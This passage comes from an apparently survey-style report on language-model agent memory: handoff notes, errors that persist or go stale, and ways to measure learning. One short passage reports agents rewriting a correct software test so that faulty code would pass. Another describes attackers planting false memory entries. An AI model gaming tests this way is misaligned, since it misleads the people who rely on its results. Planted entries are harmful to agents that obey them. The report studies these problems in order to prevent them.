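The conditions divide the loss into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The first part is the loss from changing the agent, since both agents being compared have the whole history and only one of them experienced it firsthand. The second is the loss from compressing that history once into 300 characters. The third is the additional loss from compressing repeatedly, with each note based on the one before.

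Liu ran all four conditions on the ten worlds where each of three models had lost the most. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the scores were R = 1.65, C = 3.47, F = 4.29 and M = 4.24, which gives

4.24 − 1.65 = (4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65)

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

| Model | Total loss | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
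| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Replacing the agent reduced performance little or not at all. With GPT-6 Astra, new agents that read the record did slightly better than the Memory agent, which had played every life. One possible reason is that the Memory agent could also see its earlier guesses, including the wrong ones.

When each writer could consult the full record, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 70% of its loss and GPT-6 Astra recovered 82%, even though the next player still received only 300 characters. Repeated compression had caused that share of their loss. GPT-5.6 Terra recovered 40%. It lost about as much in a single compression, so it was also worse at summarising a record it could read in full.

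These percentages may be somewhat too high. The worlds were chosen for their large measured losses, and with only three chains per world, some of those losses were probably bad luck that would not recur in another condition. Across all 56 worlds, access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or 61%. For GPT-6 Astra, it recovered 0.45 of the 0.54 marks lost on 29 worlds.

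### Why better instructions did not help

If the writers had understood the rules and merely explained them badly, clearer instructions should have helped. Liu tried several with GPT-6.1 Sol on its ten worst worlds:

| How the writer produced the note | Characters allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 300 | 1.65 |
| Revise the inherited note | 300 | 1.98 |
| List what is confirmed, ruled out and still open | 300 | 1.57 |
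| Ordinary request, with the full record | 300 | 3.47 |
| Ordinary request | 1,500 | 3.83 |
| Mark what is verified and record what is unexplained | 1,500 | 3.49 |

None of the instructions helped nearly as much as the full record. The list of open questions should have suited these worlds, but a writer can list only the possibilities it has thought of. In the sales example, the first agent would not have listed "some orders may be in dollars" as an open question. It would have needed to mention that order 1043 came from the website before it had any reason to.

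A longer note helps because it has room for such details. An ordinary note of 1,500 characters did about as well as a 300-character note from a writer who had the full record. Lengthening the ordinary note to 3,000 characters brought no further gain, nor did lengthening the other writer's note to 1,500.

The notes themselves fit this explanation. Liu had a separate model check them against a list of facts about each world. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that one note stated correctly was also correct in the next 89% of the time. A missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. If those rates held steady, and leaving aside the few facts that notes got wrong, the share x of correct facts would stop growing when losses matched gains:

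0.11x = 0.14(1 − x), so x = 56%

The notes levelled off at about 50% of the facts by the fifth life, although a designer could fit every fact into the same space. On the worlds with large losses, late notes in the ordinary chain contained 24% of the facts, compared with 47% when writers had the record.

Liu therefore advises developers to keep the raw record and give it to whoever writes the next summary, and says that this uses storage rather than context. The agent that reads the note needs no extra context, but the writer has to fit the whole record into its own. Over eight lives, the writers in the ordinary chain read eight records in total, while writers with full access read 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36. After hundreds of sessions the record might not fit, and the developer would have to choose which parts to show.

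The worlds are also small and artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses on real work would be the same size. The six models come from only two companies, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and other researchers cannot easily rerun the experiment because the code is not public.

### People did better

Liu based the design on an experiment with people, in which the chains lost much less. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, arranged 80 people into ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games with two lives per game, then left a message for the next player. The message box already contained the previous player's message, which the new player could edit or delete. Players earned a bonus that depended partly on how well the next person did.

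The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each generation completed about 1.5 more than the one before. In most games, the chains did as well as people who played alone with unlimited lives, after roughly the same number of lives. The typical message grew from two sentences to six. Better players changed it more, while those who struggled often passed it on nearly unchanged. This let a chain recover quickly, because one player might fail the first level and the next might finish the game using the same advice.

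Liu suggests that the results differed because the AI agents always met a new version of the world, so they could not pass on a route, and because many of the rules took more than one life to work out. Tessler's players also had two lives before they had to write anything, and six sentences will often exceed 300 characters. Tessler's chains were compared with a person playing alone, who forgets things, whereas Liu's Memory agent had a word-for-word record of every life, which is harder for a chain to match.

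Telling the AI writers to revise the inherited note, as people had done, raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score only from 1.65 to 1.98, so revising the note is unlikely to explain most of the gap between people and AI. To find out whether people lose less, researchers would have to test people on Liu's worlds, which have a graphical version for human players.

### How a discovery can fade

Research on how languages change offers a theory of what happens along such chains. In iterated learning, each learner gets its evidence from the previous learner. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied learners who start with the same prior, a probability P(h) for each hypothesis h, and update it by Bayes' rule after seeing data d:

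P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h)/P(d)

Each learner then picks a hypothesis at random according to these updated probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner. Under mild conditions, the chance that a learner holds hypothesis h approaches P(h) as the chain grows, whatever the first learner knew.

To see why, suppose that learners already hold each hypothesis with its prior probability. The data they produce then has the overall distribution P(d), and the chance that the next learner picks h is

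Σ_d P(h|d)P(d) = Σ_d P(d|h)P(h) = P(h)

A chain of learners that starts at the prior therefore stays there, and one that starts anywhere else drifts towards it. The drift happens because every learner applies the prior again, while the original evidence entered the chain only once.

In an invented example, an agent checks an invoice and learns that a column is in cents. Its successors never check. Each starts with a 20% expectation of cents and reads its predecessor's note, which has a 10% chance of misstating the unit the predecessor chose. It updates its expectation, picks cents with the resulting probability and writes a new note. The chance that an agent picks cents is 63% for the first successor, 43% for the second and 32% for the third. By the eighth it is 20.5%, close to the 20% expected if no agent had checked an invoice.

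The outcome depends on how the agents choose. If each took the likelier answer, it would copy the note it received. Copying mistakes would then move the chance of cents towards 50% rather than 20%, and more slowly.

The result no longer holds when agents also see the world for themselves, as real agents do. *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier work by Beppu and Griffiths in which each learner also received some fresh data. When learners passed on only examples, which their successors could not tell apart from real observations, the chain ended up no better than a single learner. When they passed on their full beliefs, with a probability for every hypothesis, the chain eventually found the truth. Passing on full beliefs is equivalent to passing on all the data that anyone in the chain has seen, much as Record relay does. In *Cultural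 Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, Bryson (2010) disputed the stronger claim that knowledge cannot accumulate unless learners communicate such beliefs. She argued that, if this were true, nobody could explain how people acquired the ability to communicate them.

Most notes fall between these extremes. Whalen and colleagues tested a middle case with more than 900 people, who had to decide which of eight blocks belonged to a category. Each person saw tests of two, four or six blocks, along with the previous person's answers for all eight. Accuracy generally improved over the first few generations and then levelled off, often before people had learned the category. With Liu's notes, the agents' scores followed a similar pattern but kept rising a little longer.

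### Taking over unfinished code

On software tasks, notes save a successor a lot of work but make less difference to whether it succeeds. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 real software problems, for example after its first edit or first test result. A new agent then took over the partly changed code with no other information, a full log of the first agent's work, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields such as changed files and remaining doubts. The first agent always ran on the same Qwen model. The table shows the median number of steps (actions and tool results) the successor needed and the share of problems it solved.

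| Successor's model | Code alone | Full log | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 steps, 46.4% | 41 steps, 52.5% | 53 steps, 51.4% | 55 steps, 50.8% |
| Gemma | 49 steps, 42.5% | 21 steps, 49.2% | 33 steps, 44.2% | 39 steps, 43.6% |
| Devstral | 175 steps, 34.3% | 73 steps, 49.2% | 123 steps, 43.6% | 125 steps, 44.8% |

With only the code, successors had to work out what the first agent had changed and why, and they often repeated its tests. The full log saved the most steps and raised the success rate for all three models, while notes produced a clear gain only for Devstral. The log lengthened the first prompt to a median of 87,000 characters, against about 10,000 for a note. Even so, successors with the log used at most half as many tokens overall as those with only the code, because they had less exploring to do.

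The success rates make the handoffs look easier than they were, because in 61 of the 181 cases the first agent had already solved the problem and the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. In the 110 ordinary unfinished cases, successors given only the code solved 14% to 24%, and those given the best kind of handoff for their model solved 24% to 28%. Gemma did slightly worse with notes than without them on these cases.

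As in Liu's results, the original record worked better than a summary, but notes kept more of the benefit here. The successor already had the problem description and the changed code, so a note did not have to include everything the first agent had learned. Each task also involved only one handoff, so KC and Budathoki did not test what happens when a fifth agent takes over from notes based on four earlier sets of notes.

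### When does inherited knowledge accumulate?

Human knowledge grows over generations because people keep useful discoveries and build on them. Researchers call this a cultural ratchet, and several groups have looked for something similar among AI agents.

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents search for food, have offspring and live for at most 100 time steps. They can leave written notes that later agents can read and change. When agents could read the notes, they developed long series of them, including one that began with offers to cooperate and grew into a detailed plan for sharing energy. The longest series averaged 175 notes in the standard setting. When agents could write notes but not read them, the series stayed short.

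The design almost guarantees that difference, because agents cannot build on notes they cannot read. The measure tracks whether notes descended from one another, not whether later ones were more accurate or useful. The notes also did not clearly help the agents survive. Populations with unreadable notes lasted longer, about 2,250 time steps on average compared with 1,670, perhaps because their agents had less to read.

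*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newcomers could learn a language that other agents had invented. In each pair of agents, one could see a fictional alien's symptoms and the other had the treatment instructions. Every character they sent used up time, so pairs of strong models invented codes. In one code, "@L12gA" meant sounding a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left.

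After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced the agent that saw the symptoms. The newcomer could read up to ten earlier rounds, but not the discussions in which the original pair had agreed on the code. On average, newcomers did better the more rounds they could read. They also asked their partners what particular codes meant, which an agent with only a note cannot do.

Some languages passed on much better than others. In one of the best examples, the success rate rose from 84.8% for the original pair to 97.0% after one agent was replaced. In one of the worst, it fell from 93.9% to 54.5%. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that language models have the ingredients for cumulative culture. However, they replaced only one agent in each pair, so they did not show a language improving over many generations.

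The clearest gains came from a system that checks knowledge before passing it on and then trains the models on it. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) describes this system, POLIS, in which four small language models write solutions to generated problems. A solution is kept only if all the other models judge it correct. The best of these solutions go into a shared memory, and the models periodically train on them by updating small adapters. Average scores on three mathematics tests and one science test rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points, depending on the model.

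| Version of POLIS | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original models, before POLIS | 41.5% |
| Complete system | 54.8% |
| Without shared memory | 49.6% |
| Without training on the solutions | 45.5% |
| Without checking by the other models | 37.8% |

Without the checks, the models ended up worse than they started. Without the training, they kept only about 4 of the 13 points gained, so most of the improvement depended on changing the weights. Models can often check mathematical solutions reliably, and each solution is complete when it enters the memory. But Liu's agents had to pass on half-formed ideas that no judge could yet mark as right or wrong. With such ideas, a strict filter might discard the odd observation a later agent would need.

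### When a different model inherits the memory

Companies replace their models often, so a memory may outlast the model that wrote it. Written notes are useful here because any language model can read them. KC and Budathoki tested all nine pairings of Qwen, Gemma and Devstral as first agent and successor. In every pairing, successors with the full log needed fewer steps than those with only the code, and notes gave most of the same reduction.

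When Devstral took over, it benefited more from Qwen's summaries than from its own. Summaries cut its median number of steps by 30% if Qwen had written them, 23% if Devstral had and 21% if Gemma had. The three models that started the work left it at different stages, so these figures do not show which model writes the best notes.

Inheriting from a stronger model can help a weaker one do things it could not have worked out alone. In the banking tests by Tablan and colleagues, Mistral Large succeeded more often with Claude Sonnet 5's notes than with its own. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found a similar effect with Llama 3.3 70B, which failed to invent a code but could partly learn those that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had developed. Llama still did much worse than stronger newcomers and achieved almost nothing in some runs.

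A weaker model can also fail even when the memory is correct, as Qwen3.5-9B sometimes did with GLM-5.3 Flash's puzzle programs. A note like "check the units first" may be enough for the model that wrote it, but a smaller model may need to know which file to open and what to divide by. A company that moves its agents to a cheaper model should therefore test them with the old memory first.

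## How errors and outdated facts pass to new agents

An agent that inherits a memory store also inherits the errors in it. It may copy a wrong answer from an old example, act on a claim that was never true, or rely on a fact that has since changed. These problems have different remedies, but several work only if the system can detect whether earlier attempts succeeded.

### Copying old answers

Many harnesses retrieve similar past tasks and their answers to give an agent worked examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when those examples are the agent's own earlier work. They used three agents running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about patients' health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks in network traffic. Each started with 100 or 180 examples, then worked through 1,200 to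 2,392 tasks.

The more a new task resembled a retrieved example, the more the agent's answer resembled the answer in that example. This helps when the old answer is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error. If the harness also stores the new answer, later tasks have two bad examples to draw on.

A small invented model shows how the errors build up. Suppose an agent gets 90% of tasks right with a correct example and 20% right with a wrong one, and each round of tasks takes its examples from the round before. If a share x of the examples is correct, the agent's accuracy in the next round is

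0.9x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 + 0.7x

If every example in memory is correct at the start, accuracy is 90% in the first round, 83% in the second and 78% in the third, and it settles at 67%. With a judge that lets every correct answer into memory but only one in five wrong ones, correct examples settle at 97% of the memory and accuracy settles at 88%.

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for what to store:

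| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On health records and driving, the agent did worse when it stored every attempt than when it kept only its original examples. Having a model choose which attempts to store helped a great deal with health records, but on driving the agent still did worse than with its original examples alone. The last row represents a human reviewer checking every attempt, which few companies could afford.

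To confirm that bad examples caused the decline, the researchers repeated the driving test with the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored path with the correct one. When the agent stored everything or relied on the model's judgment, the gap between the original and corrected versions widened over time. With the strict check, the agent started behind the corrected version but overtook it after about 2,000 tasks.

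They also tried deleting records that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results. With the strict check, this raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. Many of the deleted records came from tasks that looked similar to new ones but needed different answers. When the model was the judge, the same rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the judge's mistakes caused useful records to be deleted. Deleting rarely retrieved records was safer. With the strict check, it cut the health-records store from 1,012 entries to 302 without lowering accuracy.

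### Writing the same error again

Deleting a faulty lesson may not remove the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, distinguish two ways an error can persist. The error propagates when an agent retrieves a faulty lesson and acts on it, and reproduces when a model later reads the record of the agent's actions and writes the same error into a new lesson.

The sales agent's mistaken lesson "For monthly revenue, add up amount" could return even after someone deletes it, because the transcripts of sessions in which the agent followed it remain. Those transcripts show the agent adding up the column month after month with no complaints, so a model that summarises them could write the lesson again.

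Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which keeps trajectories and their results but no lessons. For each task, the harness either shows the agent some old records as they are or has a model extract one of three things from them: useful actions, an overall plan, or mistakes to avoid. It discards this guidance when the task ends. To choose among the four options, it looks at up to ten similar past tasks and gives each option a score:

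score = r + 0.5 √(log N / n)

Here N is the number of similar tasks, n is how many of them used the option, and r is the option's average result on those tasks, minus a small penalty for any extra model call. The average weights recent and closely related tasks more heavily. The square-root term favours options the harness has rarely tried.

The researchers tested the design on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld with three open models. After ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, agents with Anti-Persistence solved 59.9% of new tasks on average. Agents that retrieved only trajectories solved 53.5%, those that retrieved only saved lessons 49.0%, and those that retrieved both 49.3%. In a more direct comparison, the agents used freshly written guidance in both conditions, and the harness then either discarded it or saved it for later tasks:

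| Model and test | Guidance discarded | Guidance saved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Saving the guidance hurt performance in all four cases, but reproduction may not be the reason. A saved lesson can also mislead an agent directly or not suit the next task. When GPT-5.5 reviewed new lessons before they entered a lesson-only memory, the shopping score rose from 38.7% to 46.0%, but permanently adding the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%.

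The evidence that harmful lessons produce new ones is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if agents did at least five points worse on the tasks where they retrieved it than on the others. They then looked at lessons that a model had written from records made while a flagged lesson was in use. In most of the six settings, these lessons were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points. However, a lesson about hard tasks would tend to be flagged whatever it said, and so would any later lesson about the same tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found only an association. A stronger test would be to insert a known error, let agents act on it, delete it and check whether it comes back.

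A separate experiment measured the immediate effect of wrong lessons. On 30 tasks with everyday apps, Qwen succeeded 23% of the time with no lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. Qwen completed about one fewer task with incorrect lessons than with none, so the errors did little harm here.

Anti-Persistence cannot stop an agent from copying a mistake in an old trajectory. It can steer the agent towards successful trajectories, but only if the recorded results are correct. The test environments supplied these results automatically.

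### False beliefs that an agent stops testing

The clearest example of a false note holding an agent back comes from *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026). The study placed 13 agents, called Eko, on a simulated island for 30 hours each and gave them no task. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Every hour the harness cleared the agent's context and reset the island but kept the agent's notes. The agents stacked blocks, drew patterns, tested the island's physics and wrote down what they found.

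The researchers then gave each agent, along with 13 otherwise identical agents that had no notes, an hour on each of four set goals. Experience usually helped. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the beginners. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the beginners. But when the goal was to build the tallest possible tower, the groups did about equally well, and two experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any beginner.

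Agent 7, one of the weakest builders, had wrongly written in its notes that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. After the researchers erased every mention of this belief from its notes, it built significantly taller towers in five more runs.

They used the same method to check whether the agents' skills came from their true notes. Agent 2 had notes on how to create extra blocks by throwing a rock hard. Without them, it built two towers on average instead of six, and its other scores did not change. Agent 1 had noted that jumping before a throw sends a block much higher. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the highest point. But over the full hour it got more objects up there without the note, apparently because it went back to placing them. So even a true note can hurt performance if it leads an agent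 to use a worse method for a different goal. The researchers picked these three agents for the test, so it is unknown how common such effects are.

A belief like Agent 7's is hard to correct because an agent that expects placing to fail will seldom try it and so seldom see it work. Another Eko agent had recorded as fact that it could not place the rock, but when it came across this assumption, it tried again from higher up and found that it could. Most wrong notes were likely to remain because the agents rarely deleted anything.

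Agents do not always correct an error when they see contrary evidence. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory wrongly recorded that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The claim remained through repeated updates, although the agent kept observing that the pot was empty. In the same memory, an error about which room the agent was in returned after it had been corrected. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's stored examples that mentioned Tuesday all happened to involve doubling. On a new problem that mentioned Tuesday, the agent answered 122, even though it had recognised that the right answer was 61.

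A note that was reasonable when written can also cause harm later if it is too broad. *The Memory Trap* (2026) found that notes from harmless requests could lead agents in later sessions to take unwanted actions, such as rewriting a correct software test so that faulty code would pass.

More careful wording could prevent some of these errors. An agent is more likely to try placing again if it reads "placing failed twice on a slope" than if it reads "placing does not work." But agents often drop such qualifications when they write to memory. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined proposals that agents had made and users had never acknowledged. Of the proposals they stored, agents recorded 86% to 100% as confirmed information.

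Cloos and colleagues suggest letting agents compare notes as another possible remedy, because the Eko agents recorded different false beliefs and some recorded none. In the shared-memory tests by Li and colleagues, an agent with no other source repeated a lone false entry as fact 97% to 99% of the time. When a true entry stood beside the false one, only 15% of answers gave the false value alone, although another 29% gave both. A true entry helped less as false entries accumulated, and with three or more false entries beside one true entry, 42% of answers gave only a false value.

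### When a true note goes out of date

Suppose that in September the company converts its "amount" column to dollars, so that order 1043 now has the amount 19.99. The sales agent still has the note "orders.amount is in cents," which kept its totals correct before the change. Asked for September's revenue, it adds up the column, gets 524,600, divides by 100 because of the note, and reports $5,246. An agent with no memory that just added up the column would correctly report $524,600.

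Suppose the agent notices and adds a second note, "orders.amount is in dollars", without deleting the old one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models cope with this. They gave each model four numbered statements and explained that later ones replace earlier ones. In one version, the new fact came with three unrelated statements. In the other, the old fact took the place of one of the unrelated statements. Across 74 questions, including the old fact lowered accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 100% to 87.8% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. Whenever either model answered incorrectly, it gave the old value.

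The test may exaggerate the problem, because many of the old values were real facts and the new ones were invented. One update replaced Pierre Beaumarchais with Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The models may have given the old answer because they had learned it in training. Both models are also small, and the larger one was much less affected.

### Retiring entries that stop working

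Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested ways to keep an add-only memory from becoming worse than no memory once facts change. In their main test, an agent has to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks. The tasks come in four phases of 40: a stable phase, one with light changes, a full reversal in which the tools that used to work stop working, and a return. Nobody tells the agent when a phase begins. The table shows the average success rate during the full reversal, over 50 runs.

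| Memory | Success during reversal |
|---|---|
| Keep everything (append-only) | 21.0% |
| Keep the latest successful choice | 21.0% |
| No memory | 30.9% |
| Clear the memory after a failure | 79.6% |
| TEPA | 95.0% |

Keeping only the latest choice did not help, because the agent recorded a choice only when it succeeded. The agent kept using the old tool and failing, and the old entry stayed until another tool happened to work.

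TEPA files each entry under a key, such as "unit of orders.amount", with a value, such as "cents". It counts the observations that support the value, s, and those that contradict it, f, and estimates the chance that the entry is still right as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA retires an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow to drop a well-supported fact. If ten invoices had confirmed the cents note, q would be 11/12, or about 0.92, and would fall below 0.3 only after 25 contradictions. TEPA therefore also retires an entry if it has at least three recent outcomes and fewer than 34% of them were successes. A new value needs three supporting observations before it becomes a candidate replacement.

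Retired entries go into an archive that the agent does not normally search. People can inspect them there, and TEPA can restore one if it becomes true again. The 95% success rate means an average of two failures in 40 tasks, mostly just after the reversal, before enough contradictions had built up.

Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for memory to do net harm. Let p be the chance that the harness loads an outdated entry, h the chance that the agent follows it, and b the benefit of the entries that are still true. Keeping everything is worse than having no memory whenever

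p × h > b

If the harness loads the old note about cents for 80% of revenue questions and the agent follows it in 90% of those cases, the agent gets 72% of the totals wrong.

The main result is little evidence of how language models behave, because a simple program made the choices. It also depends on every entry having a clean key. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the keys, TEPA's success during the reversal fell to 77.7%. In a test where a language model answered questions about updated facts, TEPA scored 89.0% and keeping everything scored 58.3%. Keeping the newest value did as well as TEPA. On questions that combined several facts, TEPA scored 4% and keeping everything scored 8%.

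The results for user preferences are less encouraging. During a reversal, an agent that kept everything succeeded 13.8% of the time, one with no memory 83.7%, and one with an extended version of TEPA 87.2%. The extended version prevented the harm from old preferences, but over all four phases it did no better than having no memory, so remembering preferences brought no clear benefit.

### Changes that nobody announces

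TEPA retires an entry only when something contradicts it under the same key, which often doesn't happen. Suppose nobody tells the sales agent about the conversion, but a user mentions that the orders table now matches the invoices to the penny. This implies that the column is in dollars, but it doesn't mention units. The store may also contain the instruction "Flag any order with an amount above 50,000." The threshold used to mean $500 and now means $50,000, so the agent will stop flagging most large orders. The instruction doesn't mention cents, so a search for notes about units could easily miss it.

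*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 everyday conflicts like these. Some are direct, as when a user who lived in Seattle later sets up the utilities for an apartment in Portland. Others are indirect, as when a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg. For each conflict, the model gets three prompts. The first is a question about whether the old fact still holds. The second is worded as if it does, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is an ordinary request, such as one for a commute plan for the week, that the model can answer well only if it takes the change into account.

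The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the nine models tested, with CUPMem, a memory system that Chao and colleagues designed and ran on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

| Prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct | Gemini 3.1 Pro, indirect | CUPMem, direct | CUPMem, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the old fact | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
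| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |
| Average | 64% | 46% | 67% | 69% |

Gemini usually answered correctly when asked whether the old fact had changed, but when users assumed that it hadn't, its responses were mostly based on the same assumption. Overall, Gemini scored 55.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. The benchmark dates from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

Most existing memory systems did not help. GPT-4o-mini scored 8.7% with the conversations in its context window, and between 5.1% and 17.8% with five published memory systems, depending on the system. When a prompt assumed the old fact was still true, LightMem, the best of the five, retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of cases, but the model still answered wrongly in 99% of them. The problem began when LightMem stored the new information. It found the old entry for comparison 60.5% of the time, but marked only 3.3% of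 those entries for updating.

When new information arrives, CUPMem has a model review the entries it might affect, including those on other subjects. The model decides whether to keep, retire or replace each entry, or to mark the matter as unknown. Later answers can rely only on entries that are still active. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, although the model with CUPMem still handled fewer than half of the ordinary requests correctly. CUPMem also depends on a fixed set of topics about a person's life, so a company would need a different set for its databases.

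### Biased judges

A judge with a consistent preference can distort a memory even if every entry in it is accurate. In *Memory Contagion*, Zewen Liu (2026) tested this with a judge that favoured long answers. An agent wrote four answers to each question, and the harness stored the one the judge scored highest. Another agent then answered new questions with the stored answers as examples. Liu compared this agent's answers with those it gave when an unbiased judge had chosen the examples, and measured the difference by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of scores would have to shift to match the other.

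With DeepSeek V4-Chat, the distance was 13.18, so the preference for length had spread. It fell to 2.03 when a model summarised the stored answers first. With two newer models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the distance was zero, though Liu ran Claude only once. Liu also tested a judge that favoured answers citing authorities. One early run gave a distance of 11.45, but all 15 controlled runs gave zero.

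The positive result is also weak. The study used only 20 questions, and the answers chosen by the biased judge averaged 298 words, compared with 290 for the unbiased one, which seems too small a difference to explain such a large effect. Choosing the highest-scoring answer may also have favoured other qualities associated with length. The zeros for authority are also weak evidence of safety. In some of those runs, the judge gave all the candidate answers similar scores whether or not they cited authorities, so the biased and unbiased memories may have been nearly the same. At most, the study suggests that a judge's bias toward longer answers can spread through memory in one older model.

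### Planted entries

Attackers who can influence what an agent reads may also plant false entries. They may design these entries to look relevant and credible, so checking whether an entry seems plausible offers limited protection.

A memory entry is more useful when its source is recorded with it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that an agent should treat something it observed itself differently from a claim by an untrusted agent. The harness should record the source, because an agent that has believed a false claim may also misreport where it came from. If the source later proves malicious, the developer can then find everything that came from it.

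### Expiry and deletion

An expiry date is the simplest protection against outdated facts, but a note's age doesn't reliably show whether it is still true. The note that amounts were in cents was correct for months, until the conversion made it wrong in a day. If the harness deleted notes after 30 days, the agent would have to rediscover the unit every month while the note was still correct, and could still use the old note for up to 30 days after the conversion. It would be better to recheck the note whenever someone changes the table, or to compare one order with its invoice before each report.

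When the agent learns of the conversion, deleting one line will not be enough, because the old unit may remain in saved functions, transcripts and other agents' notes. If every entry lists the entries and sessions it came from, a program can find most of these and mark them for review. The program would miss the instruction about large orders if that instruction came from a person who never mentioned cents.

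The monthly totals from before September should stay because they are in dollars and still correct. The company should also archive the note about cents, with the date of the conversion, so that anyone who checks the March report can see why the agent divided by 100.

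## How learning from experience is measured

An agent can keep a large, accurate memory and still do its job no better than an agent with none. To find out whether memory helps, researchers compare an agent with its reset baseline, which is the same agent doing the same tasks with its memory wiped between tasks. Some well-known tests leave out this comparison, and others compare agents that also differ in ways unrelated to memory.

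### Why a high score is not enough

Suppose one agent answers 80% of questions about a database correctly in both its first and tenth weeks, while another goes from 40% to 65%. The first agent is more useful, but only the second has improved. That improvement may not come from learning, because the tenth week's questions may have been easier. Resetting the second agent to its initial state and testing it on those questions would show how well it could have done without its earlier experience.

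Testing what an agent remembers does not answer the question either. LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, mainly tests whether a system can answer questions about what people said earlier. The sales agent could pass such a test by saying that orders.amount is in cents, yet still report a total without dividing by 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar weakness in the STALE benchmark. For this reason, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends measuring the difference in later performance between an agent that keeps its memory and the same agent with its memory reset.

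### Four measures on one small table

Suppose the sales agent first works on revenue questions, then refunds, then stock levels. After each stage, researchers test it on all three subjects, without letting it save anything from the tests. These accuracy figures are invented.

| Experience so far | Revenue | Refunds | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reset baseline) | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Revenue | 90% | 60% | 60% |
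| Revenue and refunds | 70% | 85% | 65% |
| Revenue, refunds and stock | 75% | 80% | 85% |

Gain is the score with memory minus the score of the reset baseline. The agent ends with an average of 80%, compared with 50% for the baseline, so its gain is 30 points. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, also divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (r_memory − r_reset) / (r_max − r_reset)

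Here r is the average score and r_max the highest possible one. The sales agent's normalised gain is 30/50, or 60%.

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier experience on a subject the agent has not yet worked on. If a(i, j) is the accuracy on subject j after the first i subjects, it is the average of

a(j − 1, j) − a(0, j)

over every subject after the first. Accuracy on refunds rose from 50% to 60% before the agent had worked on any, and accuracy on stock rose from 60% to 65%, so forward transfer is 7.5 points.

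Backward transfer is the effect of later experience on subjects the agent has already learned. With T subjects in total, it is the average of

a(T, j) − a(j, j)

over every subject before the last. Revenue fell from 90% to 75% and refunds from 85% to 80%, which gives −10 points. A negative figure means forgetting. The gain of 30 points hides this loss, so researchers need to report both. *Vision-Language Navigation with Continual Learning* (2024) uses close relatives of these two measures for agents that follow spoken-style directions through buildings, and calls them unseen and seen transfer.

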